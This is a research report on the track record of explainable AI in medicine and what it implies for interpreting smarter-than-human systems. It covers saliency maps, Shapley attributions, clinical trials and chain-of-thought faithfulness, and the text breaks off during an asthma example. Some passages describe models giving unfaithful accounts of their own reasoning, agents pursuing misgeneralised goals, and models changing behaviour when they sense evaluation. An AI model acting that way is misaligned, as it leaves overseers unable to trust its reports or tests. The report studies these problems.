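# What the record of explainable AI in medicine implies for interpreting smarter-than-human systems

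## What is being compared when medical AI is used as a guide to alignment?

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to explain to people why an AI system produced a given output. It took shape around 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a programme to fund it and the European Union adopted a data-protection law containing a "right to explanation" for algorithmic decisions. As Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues recount in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), DARPA's central aim was for users to come to trust the systems.

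Medicine has tested AI explanations on real experts, using cases where the right answer is known. A doctor reads a scan with the help of an AI's output and an explanation of it, and a biopsy or the patient's later course independently establishes the right answer, called the ground truth. Explainability research outside medicine rarely tests explanations on people. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found user studies in only 11% of them.

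AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what the people responsible for them want. It is hardest when a system is smarter than its human overseers, because they cannot check many of its outputs directly. Some researchers hope to look inside such a system and find out what it is aiming for. Sceptics expect this to work no better than explainable AI has in medicine, where the results are mixed and often disappointing. Whether they are right depends on how similar the two cases are: what sort of explanation doctors got, what use they had for it, and whether a medical model contains anything that resembles an aim.

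### Why a neural network is a black box

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. In a chest X-ray classifier, the input is a list of pixel brightnesses and the output is a probability of disease. The layers in between are made of units, or neurons, each of which adds up its inputs using adjustable weights and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights, of which there may be billions, until the outputs match a large set of labelled examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

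Anyone with the model's files can look up every weight, record the activity of every neuron, change any of these numbers and run the network again, which is far more access than neuroscientists have to a brain. But the numbers come without meanings. A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity, so labelling neurons one at a time is of limited use. Barez and colleagues add that a network may rely on units of information that people have no words for.

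Good test results do not show how a network reaches its answers, because two networks can give identical answers on a test and compute them differently. One may use features that work at any hospital, while the other may use a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons irrelevant to the task. The second network may then fail at hospitals other than the one where it was trained.

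### Four kinds of explanation

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterward. In medical imaging, the familiar form is the heat map, or saliency map, an overlay marking the regions of the image that most influenced the output. One common method calculates, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. The resulting map doesn't show how the network used the regions it marks.

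An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually caused the output, and nothing guarantees this for a post-hoc method. Afroogh and colleagues argue that if a second, explanatory model matched the first completely, the first would not have been a black box, so every explanation of a true black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This seems too quick, because an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong, just as a street map can leave out most of a city and still show the streets correctly. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more forgiving standard, under which an explanation must identify all the causally important factors and relate them correctly, but need not reproduce every step.

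An inherently interpretable model avoids the problem because the model is its own explanation. Its form is simple enough that a person can read its rules or curves directly, as with a points score on a ward chart. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer these models where they are feasible, but concede that nobody knows how to build a large language model this way.

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to identify the internal computations that cause a neural network's behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* reserves the term for work that deals with the network's internals and supports causal claims. In practice, causal claims require intervention, in which researchers switch off or overwrite a component and see whether the behaviour changes as they predicted. The best-known tools are sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many candidate features,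 and circuit tracing, which follows how such features combine to produce an output.

Language models can also explain themselves in words. Chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer, and a user can also ask for a justification afterwards. Either may read well and still be unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes how researchers traced the way Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The network partly used something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and near 60, but when asked for its method, the model described the schoolbook procedure of adding digits and carrying. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives a reason to expect such mismatches, which is that a model generates its self-explanation by the same process as any other output, without access to information about how it produced the earlier answer. Medical researchers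 still rely on this kind of explanation. In a sample of 1,000 papers on chain of thought, Barez and colleagues counted 35 on medical AI, and 14 of those (40%) based a method or a safety claim on the assumption that the written reasoning reflects the real computation, compared with 21.7% of the whole sample.

The term "post-hoc" can mislead anyone arguing from medicine. Moshkovitz and colleagues apply it to heat maps, chains of thought and mechanistic interpretability, because all of them examine a model that already exists. Under that usage, a clinical trial in which "post-hoc explanations" failed seems to count against all of these methods. This report uses the term more narrowly, so such a trial counts only against the kind of explanation the doctors were shown.

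### How one post-hoc method divides up a prediction

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of a single prediction. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about their use of explanations, and 70.6% reported using some form of feature attribution. A well-known version is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together.

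For example, an invented score might estimate a hospital patient's risk of deteriorating within a day from three yes-or-no findings: age over 75, low blood pressure, and high lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen). The score starts at 10%, adds 8 points for age, and adds 16 points if the patient has both low blood pressure and high lactate. A patient with all three findings gets 34%. If half the patients in the reference group have each finding, independently of the others, the average score is 18%. The method then has to account for the 16 points by which this patient exceeds the average.

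The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* describes features entering a room in random order. Until a feature enters, the method averages the estimate over that feature's values in the reference group. With the room empty, the estimate is 18%. If age enters first, the estimate rises to 22%. Low blood pressure then raises it to 26%, and high lactate completes the dangerous pair and raises it to 34%. In this order, lactate gets 8 points and blood pressure gets 4. If lactate had entered before blood pressure, their points would have been swapped. The method averages each feature's points over every possible order.

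| Order of entry | Age | Blood pressure | Lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| age, pressure, lactate | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| age, lactate, pressure | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| pressure, age, lactate | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| pressure, lactate, age | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| lactate, age, pressure | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| lactate, pressure, age | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| **Average** | **4** | **6** | **6** |

In the notation of the course slides *Interpretable Machine Learning*, slightly simplified, the contribution of feature $j$ is

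$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{p!}\sum_{\tau}\left[v(S_\tau\cup\{j\})-v(S_\tau)\right]$$

where $p$ is the number of features, $\tau$ runs over all possible orders, $S_\tau$ is the set of features that come before $j$ in that order, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction when only the features in $S$ have the patient's own values. The contributions always add up to the gap between this prediction and the average, here 4 + 6 + 6 = 16. With many features the number of orders explodes, so real software samples them.

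A second score starts at 2% and independently adds 8 points for age, 12 for low blood pressure and 12 for high lactate. The same patient again gets 34%, the average is again 18%, and the attributions are 4, 6 and 6. But if treatment returns the patient's blood pressure to normal, the first score falls to 18% and no longer depends on lactate. The second falls only to 22%, and 12 of those points still depend on lactate. Nobody could tell from the attributions which score was in use. The attributions are correct by their own definition, but *Shapley Values* cautions that they do not support statements about how a prediction would change if an input changed. They also depend on the comparison group. Comparing this patient with other patients over 75 reduces the share due to age from 4 points to zero, although the patient and the model are the same.

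### Three jobs for an explanation

Whether 4, 6 and 6 is a good explanation depends on what someone wants to use it for. Three uses matter for the comparison with alignment, and an explanation can work well for one and be useless for another.

One job of an explanation is to expose a faulty model. Suppose the third input to the toy score recorded only whether a doctor had ordered a lactate test. Doctors order the test for patients they are already worried about, so the input would predict deterioration very well without adding anything the doctors didn't know. A developer who has time to look through a few hundred attributions could find this shortcut by repeatedly seeing "test ordered" near the top, and would need to find it only once.

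Calibrating trust in a single output is harder. It requires a clinician with one patient and a few minutes to accept the system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. An explanation can help with this only if it looks different when the model is wrong. The toy attributions fail this test, because two patients with the same findings get the same three numbers, even if only one of them will deteriorate. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi also distinguishes the two uses, favouring explanations for auditing models but fearing that they make doctors overconfident in wrong advice.

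The remaining job is to reveal what a system is aiming at. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that alignment concerns what a model optimises for, and that nobody can fully establish it without interpretability. People who use explanations for this purpose want to know how the system would behave in situations that have not happened yet, some of which cannot be safely staged in a test. Of the 34 people surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 58.8% had used explanations to build trust and 52.9% to debug models. Identifying a system's aims was not among the main goals they reported.

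### What "intention" can mean for an AI

A person's intention involves beliefs, desires and perhaps conscious experience, but alignment research needs only a stable internal goal that can be used to predict how the system will behave in new situations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a working definition, under which a system plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will bring about certain favoured outcomes.

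The paper illustrates why the new situations matter with an agent in a simple game that earned reward for opening boxes, each of which used up one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so picking up every key worked well. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent competently went on collecting keys, most of which were now useless. The goals "open boxes" and "collect keys" had fitted the training record equally well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but had learned to go to the end of the level. The reward was correct in both games. Only looking inside the agent, or happening to choose the right test, could have revealed the problem beforehand.

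*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a what-if test for intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. Alice waters her plants but would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would still set the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction was a side effect.

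A diagnostic classifier has no intention of this kind worth interpreting. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A thermostat doesn't meet this definition, because it would keep switching the heater as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. A classifier doesn't appear to meet it either, because its scores would stay the same if a hospital began sending patients with high scores home instead of to a specialist.

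However, the definition also rules out most game-playing agents once their training has ended, since their weights no longer change. Kenton and colleagues deal with this by counting the training process as part of the agent. A better criterion is probably whether predicted outcomes guide the system's choice of action. A network that answers one question about one image has no sequence of actions to plan. It may well depend on the wrong features, but finding those belongs to the task of exposing a faulty model.

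Even for systems that do act, researchers have no agreed way to read goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that behaviour can mislead, because a system may fail at something for lack of ability, and a system with bad goals may behave well because that serves them. The researchers had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through small text mazes, some of which contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. It might have had a weak goal of getting the key, or a habit left over from training text in which keys usually matter. When the researchers decoded the model's internal activity, they recovered a rough map of the maze and plans several steps long, which are the sort of things a system needs to pursue a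 goal. But they had told the model where the goal was, so this is some way from discovering an aim that nobody knew about.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is an objective fact about what goal a system has. A mouse in a maze might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and whatever goal one proposes, a slightly more detailed one is hard to rule out. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well somebody's formal model fits the system. An overseer could reply that she only needs to predict whether the system will do something terrible, which doesn't require the one true description. That works as long as the rival descriptions agree about the cases she cares about, but descriptions that agree at first can later differ, as "open boxes" and "collect keys" did once there were more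 keys than boxes.

### The argument from medicine, and where it is open to challenge

With these distinctions in place, the sceptical inference runs as follows.

1. Explanations of narrow, validated medical models did little to help experts.
2. Smarter-than-human systems are harder to explain in every relevant respect.
3. So explanations of smarter-than-human systems will help their overseers even less.

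"Validated" means that developers had checked the models against ground truth, ideally by external validation, which tests them on data from places or periods not used to build them. The argument rests on how favourable the conditions were. Each model answered one kind of question, someone could eventually find out the right answer, and the readers had trained for years in the subject. A smarter-than-human system would take on open-ended tasks whose results its overseers often could not check. It might compute with concepts they have no words for. Unlike any X-ray classifier, it might also show test awareness, meaning that it recognises when it is probably being evaluated, and Barez and colleagues warn that such a model can change its behaviour in response.

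The first premise is a claim about trials, and the trials may not support it when it is put so bluntly. "Did little to help" could mean that no readers benefited, or that benefits to some offset harm to others. It could also be true for clinicians judging single cases but false for developers looking for faults. These distinctions matter more because the conclusion people care about concerns a system's aims, and studies of classifiers cannot test whether a method identifies aims. The argument must therefore also assume that failure to calibrate trust predicts failure to identify goals.

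The methods may differ too much for the comparison to hold. If doctors gained little because heat maps were unfaithful, then methods that intervene on a model's computation and check the result may do better. But if the explanations were accurate and doctors still could not use them, more accurate explanations would not solve the problem. The claim "harder in every relevant respect" is also open to doubt, since a language model writes out reasoning that people can at least read and test, while an image classifier does not.

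The two cases also differ in who reads the explanations. A radiologist glancing at an overlay between patients is a poor stand-in for a team of specialists who spend weeks on one model, run experiments on its internals and use other AI systems to sort through millions of features. But the radiologist knows the subject at least as well as the model does, while the specialists would be studying a system more capable than themselves.

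Finally, the value of an explanation depends on what other evidence is available. Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts verify an AI's predictions against real-world outcomes, and that we give up on explaining black boxes to users. A hospital can do this because it can see whether patients recover, and when outcomes are plain, a weak explanation adds little. For a system whose work nobody can check, or whose first serious failure might be irreversible, the same weak explanation could be among the best evidence available. Overseers could therefore have reason to want explanations even if the argument's conclusion is entirely true.

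## Did explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

The sceptical argument depends on the claim that explanations of medical models did little to help experts. Two papers predicted this before researchers had run most of the relevant trials. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argued that existing methods were unlikely to earn clinicians' trust, make a model's workings transparent or reduce its biases in decisions about individual patients. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, added that explanations could do harm by making doctors more confident in a model they understood no better than before.

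### Why the critics expected explanations to fail

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not why. Suppose a model reports pneumonia and the map is brightest over the lower left lung. The model may have responded to infected tissue, the edge of an enlarged heart, or a tube that doctors inserted because the patient was already very ill. The map would look the same in each case, and a doctor who already suspects pneumonia will probably take it as confirmation. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) summarises a more general objection from Ghassemi and colleagues, that an explanation can correctly describe how a model reached its answer without giving anyone a reason to think the answer is true.

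Babic and colleagues object to how post-hoc methods work. A second algorithm finds a simple function whose outputs resemble the black box's, and the doctor reads that function. Developers fit it to the black box's predictions rather than to patients' real diagnoses, so its rationale may have nothing to do with what caused the prediction. The paper calls the result "ersatz understanding", because the doctor feels she understands the model but doesn't. Changing a few pixels can also produce a very different explanation, for no reason that even an expert could give. And people tend to fit whatever they are told into a story they already believe. The paper warns about persuasive stories by citing medicine's long history of treatments that doctors adopted and later abandoned as useless or harmful.

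Both papers recommended testing models instead of requiring explanations. Ghassemi and colleagues wanted thorough validation, including external validation. Babic and colleagues wanted more clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, to measure how well a device performs when its intended users operate it. They compared medical AI to prescription drugs. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug, but they have good reason to trust it because a regulator approved it and other experts continue to scrutinise it.

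### A trial with a deliberately biased model

Regulators were more hopeful. The US Food and Drug Administration asked developers to make the logic of their models as transparent as possible, so that clinicians could review it and catch mistakes. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this idea in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023.

In an online survey, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read up to nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

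The clinicians judged two cases without help, as a baseline, and six with an AI model's estimates for the three diagnoses. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps as well and 231 to see only the estimates. The estimates came from a standard, reasonably accurate model in three of the six cases and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one such model, which rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age from X-rays, then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted the bones, whose density falls with age, instead of the lungs. The researchers meant this to be obvious, and Jabbour told The Hospitalist that they had expected clinicians to notice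 that the model was wrong and stop relying on it.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points on its own and by 9.1 points with heat maps. According to The Hospitalist, most of the drop in accuracy with the biased model came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions that patients didn't have.

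Heat maps therefore recovered only about two of the eleven lost points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, nearly two-thirds of the original loss. The trial does not prove that heat maps are useless against biased advice, but it is strong evidence against the outcome regulators hoped for, in which clinicians see the flaw and perform as well as they would have without the advice. Even at the favourable end of the interval, clinicians who saw the biased model with its heat maps were 4.9 points less accurate than they had been without AI.

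These heat maps correctly pointed to the bones, although critics had warned that explanations would misrepresent the model. To benefit from the maps, a clinician had to know that the colours marked what the model relied on, notice that bones have little to do with pneumonia, and decide to discount the estimate. Jabbour similarly said that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A more faithful method would probably not have helped these readers. Better training might have helped, as might seeing fifty maps from the same model instead of three, but the trial tested neither. It was also a survey with no patient waiting for care, and the participants' median age was 34.

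### How often advice must be wrong to cancel the benefit

A hospital that is considering such a model needs to know whether the gains on ordinary cases outweigh the losses on biased ones. Suppose that a share $b$ of its cases get biased advice. If the model raises accuracy by $g$ points on the other cases and lowers it by $l$ points on the biased ones, the average change in accuracy is

$$(1-b)\,g-b\,l$$

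This is zero when

$$b=\frac{g}{g+l}$$

With the trial's results, the formula gives the following break-even shares.

| What clinicians saw | Gain with standard model | Loss with biased model | Break-even share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 2.9 points | 11.3 points | 20% | 3–42% |
| Estimates and heat maps | 4.4 points | 9.1 points | 33% | 13–58% |

The average benefit of the AI's estimates would disappear if the advice were biased in about one case in five, or in one case in three if the estimates came with heat maps. If one case in ten were biased, the average gain would be about 1.5 points without heat maps and 3 points with them. In the trial, half of the AI-assisted cases were biased, so the clinicians would have done better on average without any AI.

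The ranges in the table are rough. Each one runs from the smallest gain combined with the largest loss to the largest gain combined with the smallest loss, using the ends of the trial's 95% confidence intervals. This exaggerates the uncertainty somewhat, since both extremes are unlikely to occur together. But the two ranges overlap so much that heat maps may not raise the break-even share at all. The calculation also counts every error equally, though missing a case of heart failure may be much worse than treating a patient for pneumonia they don't have. And it assumes that clinicians' trust would stay fixed, but clinicians who saw the same blatant failure every week might learn to watch for it.

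Still, the point estimates are slightly better with heat maps in both conditions, so this trial is not evidence that explanations made biased advice more dangerous.

### How the reviews count successes

Other experiments with heat maps had broadly similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the heat map was added, but the gain from adding the heat map was not significant. Some neurosurgeons changed their answers after seeing the heat maps, and 31% of those changes were mistakes.

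In one study, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately when the AI's advice came with more detailed explanations than when it came alone. In another, 45 physicians in a working emergency department used an accurate model with heat maps on chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic, but they did not change their diagnoses. This suggests that they ignored good advice. Since they disregarded the model's predictions as well as its heat maps, the result provides little evidence about heat maps in particular.

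Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment left out of their main analysis because people had designed the explanations by hand. The 92 radiologists in it made 2,760 decisions, and heat maps did not reduce their over-reliance on wrong suggestions, even when the maps came with numerical information. Flaws in heat-map algorithms cannot account for this result, because no such algorithm produced the explanations.

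In the review's overall tally, however, 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic decisions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found a less favourable pattern. It included only studies with at least 30 clinicians, 13 of which measured how explanations affected performance.

| What the reviewers counted | Studies | Explanations helped | Mixed or no effect | Explanations harmed |
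|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic decisions (Ud Din and colleagues) | 34 | 23 | 10 | 1 |
| Protection against wrong advice (Ud Din and colleagues) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Performance with AI (Jackson and colleagues) | 13 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

The 23 successes partly reflect what the studies compared. The review accepted comparisons with clinicians who had no AI, so the benefit of a good prediction could be mistaken for the benefit of its explanation. Ud Din and colleagues cite the neurosurgeon study as a positive result because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but the heat maps contributed less than one percentage point of that rise.

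Many of the studies were also weak. The median study had 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated only 8 of the 51 studies at low risk of bias. Most of those 8 mainly measured whether clinicians understood or liked the explanations. The review gives diagnostic results for three of them (the neurosurgeon, breast-cancer and emergency-department studies), and none showed a clear benefit from the explanations.

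Accuracy can improve even if clinicians become worse at rejecting wrong advice, because when a model is usually right, anything that makes its advice more persuasive will tend to raise accuracy. Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which explanations made wrong advice more persuasive. Two of these are also among the five in which explanations improved performance overall.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* could not test whether explanations helped participants reject wrong advice because, as the paper acknowledges, it used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. A participant who agreed with all of the advice would have gotten a perfect score.

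Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found both benefits and harms in the broadest recent review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which covered 140 studies. Of these, 53 involved explanations or displays of the AI's uncertainty. In 38 of the 53, researchers reported that these features made the AI easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. In 22, they reported that some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much, so at least seven studies must have found both benefits and harms.

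Explanations improved overall accuracy in five of the 13 studies with the more relevant comparison, so "rarely helped" is too strong a description of their effect on accuracy. It better describes their effect on clinicians' ability to reject wrong advice, which few researchers have tested directly. The two imaging studies that reported a clear benefit, with 10 and 16 clinicians, used explanations designed specifically to stop people from agreeing too easily.

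### Written reasoning instead of heat maps

Language models can give reasons in writing, which heat maps cannot do. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasons make a difference in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of almost 14 years' medical experience and gave each one 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists wrote their diagnoses in their own words.

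One group of radiologists worked without AI. The other three groups saw different kinds of output from GPT-4, an older language model:

- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification
- a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis

The group that saw the chain of thought was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw only a diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The group that saw a ranked list was not significantly more accurate than the group without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reading the reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors.

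This is the best evidence so far in favour of explanations that experts can read, but it is weaker than it first appears, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also improved its answers. It was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out a chain of thought and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, so a radiologist who simply copied the AI would have been five percentage points more accurate with the chain of thought.

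The researchers tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the chain-of-thought group still did better. When they looked only at cases where the AI's outputs were equally right or wrong in every group, the advantage was no longer statistically significant (94.0% accuracy with the chain of thought and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis). They argue that this analysis discards the cases where the AI's help mattered most. Accuracy this high also suggests that the AI was right in nearly all the remaining cases, so the analysis provides little evidence about how radiologists handled wrong advice.

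In the study, radiologists who saw a chain of thought followed the AI's advice 30.4% of the time when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. With the diagnosis alone, the figure was 30.6%. The written reasoning does not seem to have helped them reject errors, although the 30.4% is based on only four of the 20 cases.

The larger differences appeared when the AI's diagnosis was right but its explanation contained errors. Radiologists then accepted the diagnosis 94.0% of the time with a chain of thought and 81.2% with only the answer. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, the errors should have made them more doubtful. They seem instead to have accepted the answer because the argument was detailed. This was useful in this experiment because the AI alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

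A bad format can make wrong advice harder to reject. When the AI's top diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list followed that diagnosis 80.0% of the time. The AI did not fail on the same cases in each group, so harder cases may explain part of the gap between groups. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, which discourages radiologists from considering other diagnoses. Doctors normally make such lists themselves to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early.

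### Automation bias and faulty explanations

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Even diligent, skeptical doctors can develop it. If a tool has been right many times, checking it carefully every time seems a waste of effort, so they gradually stop looking for evidence that it is wrong. An explanation is supposed to prompt them to check, but it can also make checking seem unnecessary.

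Some evidence supports this second effect. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which empty explanations, which gave no reasons for the system's recommendations, produced about as much self-reported trust as real ones. They also cite Vered and colleagues, who found that explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it. In a small medical study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even on cases the researchers had chosen because the AI had misclassified them. In an eye-tracking experiment, physicians paid no more attention to heat maps when the AI's advice was unsafe.

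He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the explanation itself is wrong. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, they built explanations for a neural network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They used a method related to the Shapley value that also credits pairs of features, to show when two findings matter in combination. Three specialists then reviewed the explanations, and the team added constraints to bring the explanations closer to accepted medical knowledge. The share of explanation items that specialists judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

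But the constraints changed the explanations and left the neural network as it was. In one example, the original explanation showed that a combination of high blood sugar and a recent dose reduction had pushed the recommended dose down. This makes no medical sense, and after the team added a constraint, the explanation showed that the same combination had pushed the dose up. If the network was making the mistake, the constraint hid it from the doctor. Constraining an explanation in this way may make it more plausible but less faithful to the network, which is very close to what Babic and colleagues feared.

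Eight clinicians set doses for 40 patients, first without help, then with the AI's recommended dose, and then with the dose and its explanation. Their average error, measured against doses chosen by an expert panel, fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89, though the last improvement was not statistically significant. Their confidence rose at each stage, from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49. Clinicians with one to three years' experience benefited most, while the accuracy of more senior ones hardly changed. Everyone saw the same patients at each stage and went through the stages in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, even with at least a week between stages.

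For another ten cases, the researchers secretly made the explanations faulty by shuffling which contribution went with which feature. The explanations then helped less and sometimes did harm, with junior clinicians affected most. So the clinicians were paying attention to the content of the explanations. But the researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so a doctor who became less sure of the dose after reading a nonsensical explanation would have lost points for what may have been a sensible reaction.

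The junior doctors gained the most from good explanations but were also the most vulnerable to bad ones. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice, and another in which explanations of low-certainty recommendations helped only the experts. Explanations may therefore not make up for a lack of expertise, because readers apparently need much of the knowledge an explanation is meant to supply in order to judge it.

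Some designers try to make it harder for doctors to agree with the AI automatically. A system can require a doctor to record her own diagnosis before it reveals its advice, or make her wait 30 seconds. In one of the two successful safety studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, the AI presented evidence both for and against a diagnosis. In the other, it displayed similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both designs give the doctor something to compare. They are promising, but the two studies included only 26 clinicians in total, too few to establish that the designs work.

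### The case for imperfect explanations

Hatherley and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can be useful even though they only approximate what a model does. They point out that doctors rely on their colleagues' explanations all the time, although human experts often cannot report accurately how they reached a judgement. Scientists also learn from idealised models that they know to be false. On this view, an explanation should be judged by whether it helps people use the system well.

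An explanation could help by letting people predict the system's behaviour. In an experiment the paper cites, Wang and Yin found that explanations made users better at predicting how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. A doctor who can do this has some understanding of the model, even if the explanation leaves out most of the computation. But the benefit must depend on the method, since the attributions of 4, 6 and 6 in the toy example were compatible with two scores that responded quite differently to treatment.

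The comparison with human explanations also supports both sides, because an explanation that doesn't match the real cause can justify a decision already made and still be a bad guide to what the decision-maker will do next. In a footnote, Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of money, when his real concern is how the change would affect his own role. The lack of money might be a good reason to reject it, but anyone who believed it was his actual reason would wrongly expect him to agree once funds became available.

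The best medical evidence that explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice comes from an experiment by Senoner and colleagues (2024). Radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's predictions alone. The heat maps made them more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones, a calibrated trust that explanations in other studies failed to produce.

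The task may account for the difference from Jabbour's trial. When a heat map marks where a lesion should be on an X-ray, the radiologist can look there and judge for herself. Working out why a patient cannot breathe also requires the history and laboratory tests, so checking one spot on the image cannot settle the question. Perhaps explanations help when they direct experts to evidence that they can check without trusting the model. Three small studies of prostate scans fit this idea. In two of them, radiologists got little from heat maps, and in one of those they complained that the maps marked the wrong places. In the third, explanations that used familiar medical concepts improved radiologists' scoring. However, the breast-cancer study counts against the idea, because its explanations also marked the tumour's location and accuracy still fell.

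Babic and colleagues, who criticize post-hoc explanations, still accept that researchers can build several different approximations of a black box and use them to generate hypotheses about it. Researchers can then test each hypothesis on other cases and discard the ones that fail, but a doctor treating a single patient has no opportunity to do this.

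## When has inspecting a medical model revealed a fault?

Developers and researchers who audit a whole model can compare thousands of cases and run an experiment when something looks wrong. They have exposed serious faults in medical models this way, including one that could have kept high-risk patients from being admitted to hospital.

### The rule that asthma lowers risk

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns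 a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Researchers on the project also tried a less accurate method that produces readable if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This described the data correctly, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If they stay out of hospital, their risk is much higher.

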